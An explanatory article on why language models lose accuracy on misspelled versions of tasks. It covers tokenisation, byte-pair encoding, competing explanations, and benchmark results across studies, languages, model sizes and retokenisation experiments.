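# Why language models fail on misspelled versions of tasks they can solve: tokenisation, lost information and reasoning shortcuts

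## What a typo does to the text a language model receives

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots built on such models can answer many questions written in ordinary sentences. Typing errors in a question make a wrong answer more likely, although people read misspelled text with little effort. Older language software had the same weakness. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) identifies machine translation as the busiest field for research on misspellings between 2017 and 2022.

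Here is an invented problem of the kind researchers use:

> Maria had 15 pencils. She gave 5 to her brother and lost 3. How many does she have left?

And here is the same problem, typed carelessly:

> Maria had 15 pencisl. She gave 5 to her brohter and losr 3. How many does she have lfet?

The numbers are intact, and a reader gets 7 from either version. A model that gets 7 from the clean version can apparently do the subtraction, but models sometimes fail on mistyped versions of problems they can otherwise solve. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, describe an example from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems that much of this research uses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, gave the correct answer, 14, to the clean text. After a few wrong keystrokes, it gave 4, a number copied from the problem. Typos also lowered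 the scores of a newer, larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026.

When a model answers a misspelled question wrongly, it may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well about a question that reached it in damaged form. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that depend on the letters inside words, notes that errors in handling those letters are often confounded with errors in reasoning. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the model receives.

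### From letters to tokens

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A program called the tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token is often a word or part of a word. Each token has a numerical ID that identifies a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training and uses as its starting representation of the token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokeniser may keep as a single token while another may split it into "dog" and "s" and leave the model to combine them.

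The ID for "left" does not record that the word contains an f, so a model learns about spelling only indirectly, from the text it trains on.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the representation at each position with a weighted sum of information from other positions. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one token means less on the rest. To answer the pencil problem, a model has to combine the numbers 15, 5 and 3 with the words "gave", "lost" and "left". A misspelled word can interfere with this because its own representation may be poor and because it may draw weight away from other words.

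Most current tokenisers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted for translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to handle other words. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a chosen number of merges. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces.

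Suppose, as a toy example, that the training text contains only three words: "left" six times, "lend" three times and "soft" twice. The tokeniser starts with the 26 letters as its vocabulary and is allowed three merges.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + e | 9 (six in "left", three in "lend") | le |
| 2 | f + t | 8 (six in "left", two in "soft") | ft |
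| 3 | le + ft | 6 | left |

The vocabulary now has 29 entries. To encode new text, the tokeniser splits each word into letters and applies the three merges in the order it learned them. For "left" this gives l-e-f-t, then le-f-t, then le-ft, and finally left, which is a single token. The same rules encode a misspelled version of the word quite differently.

| Typed | What happened | Tokens in the toy vocabulary |
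|---|---|---|
| left | correct | left |
| lfet | two letters swapped | l, f, e, t |
| keft | neighbouring key struck | k, e, ft |
| lft | letter missing | l, ft |
| leftr | extra key struck | left, r |
| lend | correct | le, n, d |

The misspelling "lfet" contains all four letters of "left", but l is no longer next to e, and f is no longer next to t, so no merge applies and the token "left" does not form. In "leftr", the token "left" remains, followed by an extra r.

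Real vocabularies are far larger. The conventional tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compare hold between about 32,000 and 256,000 entries, so a misspelled word usually breaks into a few chunks rather than single letters. Most of those tokenisers split "capitall", an old spelling of "capital", into "capit" and "all". The tokeniser of XGLM, a multilingual model, keeps the word whole by splitting it into "capital" and "l". The split depends largely on the text the tokeniser learned from. If that text came from the web and contained "teh" often enough, "teh" may have its own token.

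Tokenisers can also split correctly spelled words, as "lend" shows in the toy example. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives real cases: "bury" becomes "b" and "ury", and "Ostriches" becomes four pieces. Fragmentation here therefore means that a tokeniser splits a word into more, smaller or rarer tokens than its correct spelling would give.

A word's pieces can be worse input than the whole word, partly because the embedding table contains no rule for combining them. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared embeddings for "assignment" and its parts "assign" and "ment", and found a cosine similarity of 0.21. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the embeddings had little in common. But embeddings are only the model's starting point. Later layers can combine pieces, and *Word Recovery in Large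 Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models often rebuild a whole word internally from its fragments.

### Which errors researchers test

According to Sperduti and Moreo, neither linguistics nor language technology has an agreed definition of a misspelling. They distinguish natural misspellings, which researchers collect from real text, from synthetic ones, which a program inserts. Nearly all experiments on reasoning use synthetic typos, so that experimenters have both a clean and a misspelled copy of every question.

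Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, work with four basic types. They illustrate them on the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously":

- replacement of a letter, usually by a neighbouring key ("ideaa")
- insertion of an extra letter ("greenm")
- deletion of a letter ("Coorless")
- transposition of two adjacent letters ("furioulsy")

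Two of these are standard artificial typos in the research. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and a letter swap exchanges two adjacent letters. The typo rate is how much of the text the program damages. For Zhu and colleagues, a rate of 0.1 means one word in ten has a single error.

Artificial typos may not resemble human ones, so Zhao and colleagues' program follows each language's keyboard layout, puts typos in long words more often than in short ones, and swaps letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. The researchers showed people 15 English sentences with these typos and 15 with typos generated without regard to the keyboard layout. On average, people judged 10 of the keyboard-based sentences natural, compared with about 5 of the others.

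Studies differ on whether the program that adds typos may alter numbers. Zhao and colleagues exclude them, both as digits and as words such as "three", because a changed quantity would make the correct answer wrong. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, protect numerals for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues allow errors in numbers, so a letter swap can turn 15 into 51, a valid number that changes the problem. This may partly explain why swaps did more damage than keyboard noise on arithmetic in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but less in those of Hu and colleagues.

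### Five changes in one keystroke

An experimenter who inserts a typo and watches the score fall has changed several things at once.

A typo changes the token IDs the model receives, so the model looks up different embeddings. This can happen even when the typo doesn't split the word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Both words are single tokens, yet the change led 6 of their 14 models to a wrong answer.

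A typo usually changes the token boundaries too. The boundaries can also change while the text stays the same, because the vocabulary nearly always allows more than one way to split it into tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with the space before it, which may be a single token but can also be built from the space plus "cat", or from the space plus "c" plus "at". The split that the tokeniser produces by default is called the canonical tokenisation, and giving the model a different split of the same text is called retokenisation.

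Hu and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on questions altered in 18 ways. They measured what share of the clean question's tokens survived each alteration and what share of the altered question's tokens were new. The share that survived correlated with the change in accuracy at 0.79, and the share that was new at only −0.28. This suggests that "leftr" should lower accuracy less than "lfet", and in their tests extra letters did lower it less than replaced ones. However, the correlation is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because a rewrite that removes tokens may also remove information. Many of the 18 alterations rewrote the question in a spoken style, and the one that destroyed the most tokens cut the question down to its essentials.

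Typos also make the prompt longer. In the GSM8K case in which 14 became 4, they increased the input from 48 tokens to 63. The average increase is much smaller. Over 500 GSM8K problems, Zhu and colleagues found that one typo per ten words raised the average from 59 tokens to 62. To test whether length matters by itself, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which add tokens but leave the original words whole. The fillers raised the average to 63 tokens, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 69.4% to 68.6%. Length is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although padding with neutral words to 62 tokens gave an accuracy of 66.2%, lower than the 68.2% that the same model reached with swapped letters.

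Mistyped text is also less familiar to a model because less of it appeared in training. Zhao and colleagues found that models handled human-like typos better than arbitrary ones, and suggest that the training text contained similar typos. The effect of familiarity is hard to separate from that of token boundaries. Zheng and colleagues split correctly spelled text into single characters and gave it to base models, which have not yet had the further training that makes a chatbot. The models then produced misspelled text, such as "haviin" for "having". Base models apparently treat an oddly split correct word much like a misspelling.

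Finally, a typo can change the meaning. "Weak" for "week" is a mild case because the rest of the sentence shows which word was meant, but if 15 is mistyped as 51, nothing in the sentence shows the error.

### Three explanations

The explanations on offer each blame a different part of this bundle.

According to the fragmentation account, a misspelled question keeps all its information but is split into tokens that the model has rarely seen together. The model then forms a poor representation of the word, or attends to the wrong places, and its reasoning starts from bad input. Zhu and colleagues argue that this fragmentation, not prompt length, is the main cause of the drop in performance. But models cope with many fragmented words, including correctly spelled ones like "bury", so defenders of the account need to explain which fragments do harm and why.

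The lost-information account holds that the typo has removed something the answer needs. If 15 has become 51, no tokeniser or amount of reasoning can recover the 15, and a human reader would fail too. A rough check is whether a careful person who saw only the mistyped text could still answer. For the pencil problem they clearly could, so the strict form of this account does not explain a failure there. A looser form might, because recoverable information can still take work to recover. "Losr", for example, could stand for "lost" or "lose", and a reader has to use context to decide. A few such words in one sentence take more work.

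The third account is that the model solved the clean question with a shortcut, a rule that gets the right answer from surface features that go with it, without the steps the task requires. For the pencil problem, the rule might be to subtract the small numbers from the big one when "gave" and "left" appear. This yields 7, but it would yield the wrong answer if Maria's brother had given her the five pencils. Remembering the problem and its answer from the training text is an extreme case of a shortcut. A typo in "left" may remove the cue. On this view, the clean score already overstated the model's ability, and the typo did not damage that ability. But the damaged word also matters to a model that reasons properly, so a failure after a typo fits the shortcut account, but showing that there was a shortcut takes another test.

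More than one of these explanations can be true. A typo may hide the cue "left" by splitting the word into fragments, and the model may then fail because its shortcut depended on that cue. Within one benchmark, a model may fail some questions because a typo changed a digit and others because a typo split a verb into several tokens. Measuring how much each explanation contributes requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed. There are four such changes to consider, and the explanations predict different results for only some of them.

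| What the experimenter does | Damage from fragmentation | Lost information | Exposed shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Splits the same text differently | Accuracy falls | No change, since every character is still there | Accuracy falls only if the shortcut depends on particular tokens |
| (b) Gives the typo to a byte-level model | Little or no loss | The same loss as in a model with ordinary tokens | Loss remains if the typo hides the cue |
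| (c) Replaces a number or name with another, correctly spelled | No change, unless the new word splits into more pieces | No change, since the new question is complete | Accuracy falls if the shortcut depended on the old number or name |
| (d) Repairs the spelling correctly | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers |

Retokenisation, in row (a), best distinguishes the fragmentation explanation from the lost-information explanation. It is a weak test of the shortcut explanation, because nobody knows in advance whether a given shortcut depends on tokens or on something more abstract.

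The byte-level model in row (b) reads text as single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. An English letter is one byte. The model has no long tokens to break, so "lfet" differs from "left" only in the order of two units. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, a character error changes a sequence of familiar bytes predictably, whereas a conventional tokeniser may produce quite different pieces. The misspelled word is still unfamiliar as a whole, so the table lists "little or no loss" rather than "none". The comparison is fair only if the two models had similar training.

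In row (c), the experimenter has to score the model against the answer to the new question. If Maria starts with 16 pencils, the correct answer is 8, which a model will get by subtracting but not by recalling 7. Hu and colleagues use a variant that combines new problems with typos. If typos harm performance by blocking recall of a memorised solution, they should do less harm on problems the model has never seen.

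Row (d) is the most natural experiment but the least informative. Zhu and colleagues replaced the fragments of each damaged word with the exact tokens of the clean word, and accuracy on GSM8K returned to its clean level in all four models they tested. They conclude that the damage lay in the token sequence and that the reasoning was intact. The conclusion about the token sequence is sound, but the one about reasoning does not follow. The repaired input is identical to the clean input, so a model that solved the clean problem by a shortcut will solve the repaired one the same way. The recovery also does not rule out lost information, because the experimenters had the original text. They could restore a 15 that had become 51, which a spelling checker given only the mistyped version could not do.

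## How much accuracy typos cost in benchmark tests

The study by Zhu and colleagues, presented in 2026 at the language-technology conference EMNLP, is a good place to start, because it tests typos and a nearly harmless change on the same benchmarks. The researchers used four open models of similar size, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B date from 2024, and Qwen3.5-9B from 2026. Each model took four tests:

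- BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage
- PIQA, a choice between two ways of doing an everyday physical task
- HellaSwag, a choice between four continuations of a short text
- GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems

The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each test and ran each experiment three times with different random choices. They damaged 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, with either keyboard noise or letter swaps. For comparison, they added fillers such as "um" to clean questions. The typos fell on random words, but experimenters who choose the words can lower accuracy more with fewer typos.

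These are the scores of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, in percent correct:

| Typo rate | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 69.2 | 83.6 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |
| 20% | 46.1 | 33.8 | 84.2 |
| 30% | 19.1 | 16.3 | 84.0 |

Even one typo in twenty words lowered this model's accuracy by 8.5 points with keyboard noise and 15.3 points with swaps. Fillers never lowered it by more than a point.

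Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable, since GSM8K scores fell furthest as typos increased. That conclusion needs a correction for guessing. Here are the averages over the four models at a typo rate of 10%:

| Test | Expected from guessing | Clean | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50 | 85.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| PIQA | 50 | 79.7 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
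| HellaSwag | 25 | 61.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K | about 0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 44.4 |

Guessing gets half the PIQA questions right, so PIQA has fewer points to lose than GSM8K, yet keyboard noise lowered its score by more. The clean PIQA score was about 30 points above guessing, and keyboard noise and letter swaps each removed more than half of that margin. Letter swaps removed about a third of the GSM8K score. At a typo rate of 30%, keyboard noise lowered the average PIQA score to the level of guessing, while the models still solved about a fifth of the GSM8K problems. Where GSM8K loses the most points, this is partly because it has the most to lose, so these figures don't establish that arithmetic reasoning is more fragile than physical common sense.

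### Newer models and reasoning mode

Zhu and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, at a typo rate of 10%. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, keyboard noise lowered its average score over the four tests by 9.3 points, from 90.8% to 81.5%. When it reasoned at length before answering, it lost 14.7 points, falling from 90.5% to 75.8%, about as many as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost. The researchers suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it.

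This result is surprising, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers used only 100 questions per test, so each average is based on 400 answers. With keyboard noise, GPT-5.4 gave 37 fewer correct answers with reasoning off and 59 fewer with reasoning on. HellaSwag accounts for 17 of the 22 extra losses. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss, from 16 answers to 8. On GSM8K, where step-by-step work matters most, reasoning increased the loss by 5 answers with keyboard noise and by 8 with letter swaps.

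With 100 questions, chance alone can move a score near 85% by about 7 points in either direction. When GPT-4o answered GSM8K questions directly, without writing out steps, it scored 42% on clean text and 50% on text with keyboard noise. Typos are very unlikely to have made the arithmetic easier, so the 8-point increase is probably due to chance.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect in the opposite direction. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice tests with three kinds of damage: typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the average accuracy loss from 2.79 points to 2.38. Typos alone lowered the model's accuracy by roughly 2% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. The two studies used different models, tests and ways of eliciting reasoning, so their results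 do not strictly contradict each other. Reasoning did not come close to removing the loss in either study.

GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest model in any published typo test, so how its successors compare is unknown.

### Conflicting scores for one model

Anyone who wants a single figure for the cost of typos meets a difficulty inside Zhu and colleagues' own paper. Four of their experiments measured Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K at a typo rate of 10%:

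| Experiment | Questions | Clean | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1,000, three runs | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Typos against added length | 500 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Replacing the embeddings of damaged words | 100 | 80 | 42 | not tested |
| Repairing the prompt | 100 | 81 | 65 | 67 |

Keyboard noise lowers accuracy by 18 points in the first experiment, 5 in the second, 38 in the third and 16 in the fourth. Letter swaps lower it by 27.8 points in the first experiment and 1.2 in the second.

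Zhu and colleagues explain part of this. Their repair experiments used different questions and prompt templates, and they warn against comparing accuracies across them. They also wrote a separate typo program for a further pair of experiments, described in an appendix. Neither fact explains the gap between the first two rows. The clean scores in those rows differ by less than half a point, so the questions and prompts were probably similar. Drawing 500 questions at random could move a score by about 4 points, far less than the gaps of 12 and 26 points. The remaining explanation is a difference in the typos themselves. The program may have spared numbers in one experiment and damaged them in the other, but Zhu and colleagues do not say.

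Scores within a row can still be compared, since they presumably come from the same set-up. But the length comparison in the previous section comes from the second row, where letter swaps barely changed the scores, so it cannot explain the 27.8-point drop that swaps caused in the main comparison.

### Why other studies report smaller losses

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, also used GSM8K. They inserted typos with MulTypo, the keyboard-based program of Zhao and colleagues, at much higher rates:

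| Model | Clean | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 58.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B still solved 68.1% of the problems when they had seven typos for every ten words. In Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, the newer and slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B solved 19.1% with three typos for every ten words. A difference in ability cannot explain this, because the more capable model did worse.

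The kind of typo is a better explanation. MulTypo never changes the first letter of a word, and it leaves numbers unchanged, whereas Zhu and colleagues' program can damage them. If a problem contains four numbers and each has a 30% chance of damage, all four survive in only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24% of the copies. A model that read every misspelled word perfectly would still get most of the problems wrong. This is a rough upper estimate of the damage, since a swap cannot change a one-digit number, but it shows that tasks can differ greatly between two studies with the same nominal typo rate.

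Accuracy fell least in the French tests. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on seven kinds of multiple-choice question. Replacing letters with their neighbours on the French AZERTY keyboard in 10% of the words lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points, depending on the model. Dropping apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") or accents ("ecole" for "école") lowered it less.

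The French study mostly tests the effect of misspelling itself, because several rules keep its typos from removing much information. The program that adds the typos leaves numbers and words of fewer than four letters alone, and it never changes the first letter of a word. It also rejects any typo that spells another common French word, which rules out the French equivalents of changing "week" to "weak". Three human reviewers checked a sample to make sure that the questions still had the same answers.

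The answer format matters too. Yu and colleagues computed the probability that each model gave to each answer letter and took the highest as its choice, so the models wrote nothing. A model tested this way cannot go wrong partway through a written calculation or give its answer in an unexpected form, but both can happen in free-text tests. Liu and colleagues, for example, marked a GSM8K reply wrong whenever they could not extract an answer from it.

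The closest comparison between the two extremes is on HellaSwag, which Yu and colleagues used in a French version. With keyboard typos in 10% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B lost 17.0 points in English and Qwen3-8B lost 3.1 points in French. The languages and models differ, and the French figure comes from 160 questions, so it amounts to five answers. Still, a gap this large on the same kind of question suggests that much of the difference comes from how the studies inserted typos and scored answers.

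Yu and colleagues found that the correct answers that turned wrong were mostly on questions where the model's two most probable options were already close in probability before the researchers added typos. A benchmark with many such questions will show a bigger loss than one where the model's top option is well ahead, even if the typos shift the model's probabilities equally in both. In all six models the predicted probabilities became less accurate, including in those whose choices hardly changed, so the small French losses do not mean that the typos had no effect.

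### Differences between tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Typos did little harm on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The Qwen models' scores on it barely changed at a typo rate of 10%. On MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, the same models fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Altered quantities cannot explain this drop, because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. The drop is therefore better evidence that reasoning tasks are sensitive to misspelling than Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K scores. However, the sentence task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%, which limits how far typos can lower its scores.

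Typos do not necessarily reduce accuracy more on harder questions. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU declined steadily as typos increased, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, showed no clear trend. *LANTERN* attributes this to GPQA's difficulty outweighing the effect of typos. A simpler reason may be that small models answer few GPQA questions correctly except by guessing, and typos do not make guesses less accurate. Zhu and colleagues mention the same problem with competition mathematics. They chose school algebra as their harder test, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68% on clean text, 62% with keyboard noise and 60% with swaps.

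The measured effect of typos also depends on how replies are marked. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on two open-ended writing benchmarks at a typo rate of 70%. In IFEval, a program checks whether each reply obeys every explicit instruction, and the share of successful replies fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. In AlpacaFarm, another language model compares each reply with a reference answer and picks the better one, and GPT-5.2's score fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. A typo in a required keyword can make a reply fail an exact check, while a model judging general quality may not penalise it.

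Zhao and colleagues found that further training to follow instructions raised models' scores on clean text, but the trained models often lost at least as many points to typos as models without that training. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised the Gemma and Qwen models' scores on both clean and misspelled text, but the gap between the two scores barely changed.

### Differences between languages

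The effect of a typing error depends on the writing system. People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, and a program called an input method converts the letters into Japanese characters. The word for "participation" is typed as "sanka". If the last two letters are swapped, the input method turns "sanak" into two unrelated characters and a stray k, and the whole word is lost.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated this process on 384 multiple-choice questions with 11 models. Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean text, 56.2% with swapped keys and 54.2% with wrong keys. On one of the three benchmarks, JCommonsenseQA, swapped keys lowered accuracy by 10.9 points and wrong keys by 11.7. On JMMLU, the Japanese counterpart of MMLU, swapped keys lowered it by only 2.5 points. This difference may be because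 JCommonsenseQA questions are usually short. Every question received at least one typo, and a short question has less context to make up for it.

Replacing a word with another that sounds the same lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though one such replacement turned "currently" into "original sin". The models could apparently answer without the damaged word. However, the researchers replaced only words on a prepared list, and few questions may have contained a listed word that mattered to the answer.

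Zhao and colleagues compared eight languages. They report relative losses, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models' scores fell by 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. The Gemma models' scores fell by 11.9% in Russian but rose by 2.0% in English. The researchers conclude that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training text and a familiar script. This is roughly right, although the Qwen models lost less in French, German and Russian than in English. Not every benchmark exists in every language, so some of these differences may come from the mix of tasks.

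Zhu and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 30 points on school arithmetic with keyboard noise in Chinese, far more than it lost with keyboard noise in English. Their Chinese noise replaced a character with one close to it in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Nobody types by Unicode number, so typists wouldn't make these errors, and the 30-point loss is weak evidence of how ordinary Chinese typos affect accuracy. For Korean, *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) covers errors in the individual letters that make up a syllable block.

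### Differences between model sizes

Larger models usually lose less accuracy to typos. The French study shows this most clearly, because it compares models of one family on the same questions. Keyboard noise lowered accuracy by 4.02 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.50 for Qwen3-14B and 0.89 for Qwen3-32B. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the relative loss of the Gemma models fell from 9.9% for the smallest to 3.7% for the largest, but the Qwen models showed no such pattern, losing 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, letter swaps lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 13 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 27.8 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Keyboard noise lowered the larger model's accuracy by only one point.

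*LANTERN* concludes that larger models are not necessarily more robust to typos. For each of six tests, Romanou and colleagues recorded the largest drop in accuracy caused by any change to individual words. The average drop was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 9.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The changes included deleted words and altered spacing, so the figures for typos alone would be lower.

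A weak model can also seem more robust to typos than it is. In the Japanese study, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, lost about 2 percentage points to either kind of typing error, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 6 to 8. But the small model scored only 35.2% on clean text, where guessing gives 25%. It lost about a fifth of its margin above guessing, while the larger model lost between 13% and 17%.

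### Natural misspellings and real messages

Nearly all these figures come from typos that a program inserted. Zhao and colleagues made one direct comparison with natural errors, using corrections from the edit history of Wikipedia. They put these errors into their test questions and did the same with MulTypo and with a simpler program that ignores the keyboard. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters then scored as follows on multilingual school arithmetic:

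| Source of errors | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia corrections | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Program that ignores the keyboard | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

Natural errors and MulTypo's typos were equally harmful at a rate of 10%, but natural errors were far more harmful at 70%. Across five tasks and three rates, the model scored highest on MulTypo's typos in 12 of 15 cases. Studies that use MulTypo, including Liu and colleagues' study, may therefore understate the effect of real mistakes at high rates. But the Wikipedia collection also contains edits that go beyond typos by replacing a word with one of a different meaning. Neither source covers typing on phones, where people make different errors and autocorrect changes some of them into other words.

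Real messages are harder to use, because an experimenter needs a clean copy of each one to measure how much the misspellings reduce accuracy. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), a benchmark of noisy patient narratives, notes that text written by patients mixes misspellings with slang and vague descriptions of symptoms. Any of these could explain a wrong diagnosis. The paper describes language models as surprisingly robust to such noise and partly attributes this to tokenisation, since a model can still use the familiar pieces of a misspelled word. This contrasts with the fragmentation account, in which tokenisation causes the failures.

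### What a lower score leaves open

The clearest result in these studies is that typos lower accuracy but filler words barely do. All three explanations predict this, because filler words do not break other words into fragments, remove information or hide the cue that a shortcut depends on. The advantage of larger models does not show which explanation is right either, because these models may be better at rebuilding fragmented words, better at inferring missing content or less dependent on shortcuts.

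Checking whether misspelled questions keep the information needed to answer them would help to separate lost information from tokenisation and reasoning shortcuts as causes of failure, but researchers get different results. Liu and colleagues had members of their team compare 45 questions and prompts with misspelled copies. On average across six benchmarks, they judged that the meaning and key information had survived in 88.3% of the copies at a typo rate of 10%, and in 63.3% at a rate of 70%. Romanou and colleagues, relying largely on a language model as judge, checked whether the correct answer was unchanged and the necessary information was still there. They found no crucial loss in 99.8% of cases across all the kinds of damage they tested.

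Even an agreed figure would not show why a model failed on a particular problem. GPT-5.2 lost only 1.3 points on GSM8K at the typo rate where Liu and colleagues' raters found content missing from about one in nine copies of the problems. Either the missing content was not needed for the answer, or the model could infer it. Accuracy can also fall sharply without typos. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the GSM8K problems in simulated learners' English, GPT-5.2 scored between 71.7% and 87.4%, lower than its score at a 70% typo rate. The raters found that many of these rewrites had also lost content.

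A benchmark records only whether the final answer was right, so a misread word, a changed number and a lost cue all score zero.

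## Tests that change the token boundaries and leave the text alone

Typo experiments cannot separate the harm done by broken tokens from the harm done by wrong letters, so an experimenter who wants to measure the first has to break tokens without misspelling anything. Zhu and colleagues analysed 4,160 examples and found that fragmentation was the best single predictor of a correct answer turning wrong, with nearly double the odds at higher fragmentation. But the highly fragmented texts in their data were also the misspelled ones, so the same pattern would appear if only the wrong letters did harm.

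Retokenisation keeps every character and moves only the boundaries. The toy vocabulary from the first section held the 26 letters and the tokens "le", "ft" and "left", which gives five ways to build the word "left":

- left (the canonical tokenisation)
- le, ft
- le, f, t
- l, e, ft
- l, e, f, t

All five splits spell "left". The misspelling "lfet" becomes l, f, e, t, the same four tokens as the last split, in a different order. If a model handles l, e, f, t but fails on l, f, e, t, the number of tokens cannot be the reason it fails.

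Researchers mostly use two kinds of split. A letter-by-letter split gives every character its own token, and a random split picks one of the possible divisions with equal probability. To make a random split, the program that Zheng and colleagues wrote counts the ways to finish the word after each possible first piece. For "left", there are two ways after "l", two after "le" and one after "left", so the program chooses these pieces with probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. It then does the same for the rest of the word, so all five splits are equally likely. If it chose evenly among the three first pieces instead, it would keep the whole word a third of the time.

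Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, point out that rewording a prompt or adding typos changes the text as well as its tokens, whereas retokenisation changes only the tokens. But retokenisation also usually makes the input longer, makes the model look up different embeddings, and produces a sequence that almost never occurs in training on canonical tokenisations. A drop in accuracy is the combined effect of these changes, and none of it can come from lost information.

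### Results on twenty benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues' 2025 study is the broadest test in English. They tested three open instruction-tuned models (models trained further to work as chatbots) on 11 multiple-choice benchmarks and 9 that require a short written answer. For each benchmark they calculated retention, the score on resplit text as a percentage of the score on normally split text. The table shows average retention over all 20 benchmarks, then accuracy on GSM8K.

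| Model | Retention, random | Retention, letters | GSM8K, canonical | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

Qwen lost 8.5 points on GSM8K when every word was split into single letters, a format it had not been trained on, while OLMo lost 35.8 points. The three models rank in the same order as they do on normal text, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models are generally more robust to unusual splits.

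Retention on multiple-choice benchmarks needs the same correction for guessing as the typo scores. On COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question, letter-by-letter splitting lowered OLMo's accuracy from 93.8% to 60.2%. OLMo retained 64% of its original accuracy, but it would have retained 53% by guessing. Its margin above guessing fell by about three quarters. Qwen's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 89.6%, which reduced its margin by about a sixth, so it still looks robust after the correction.

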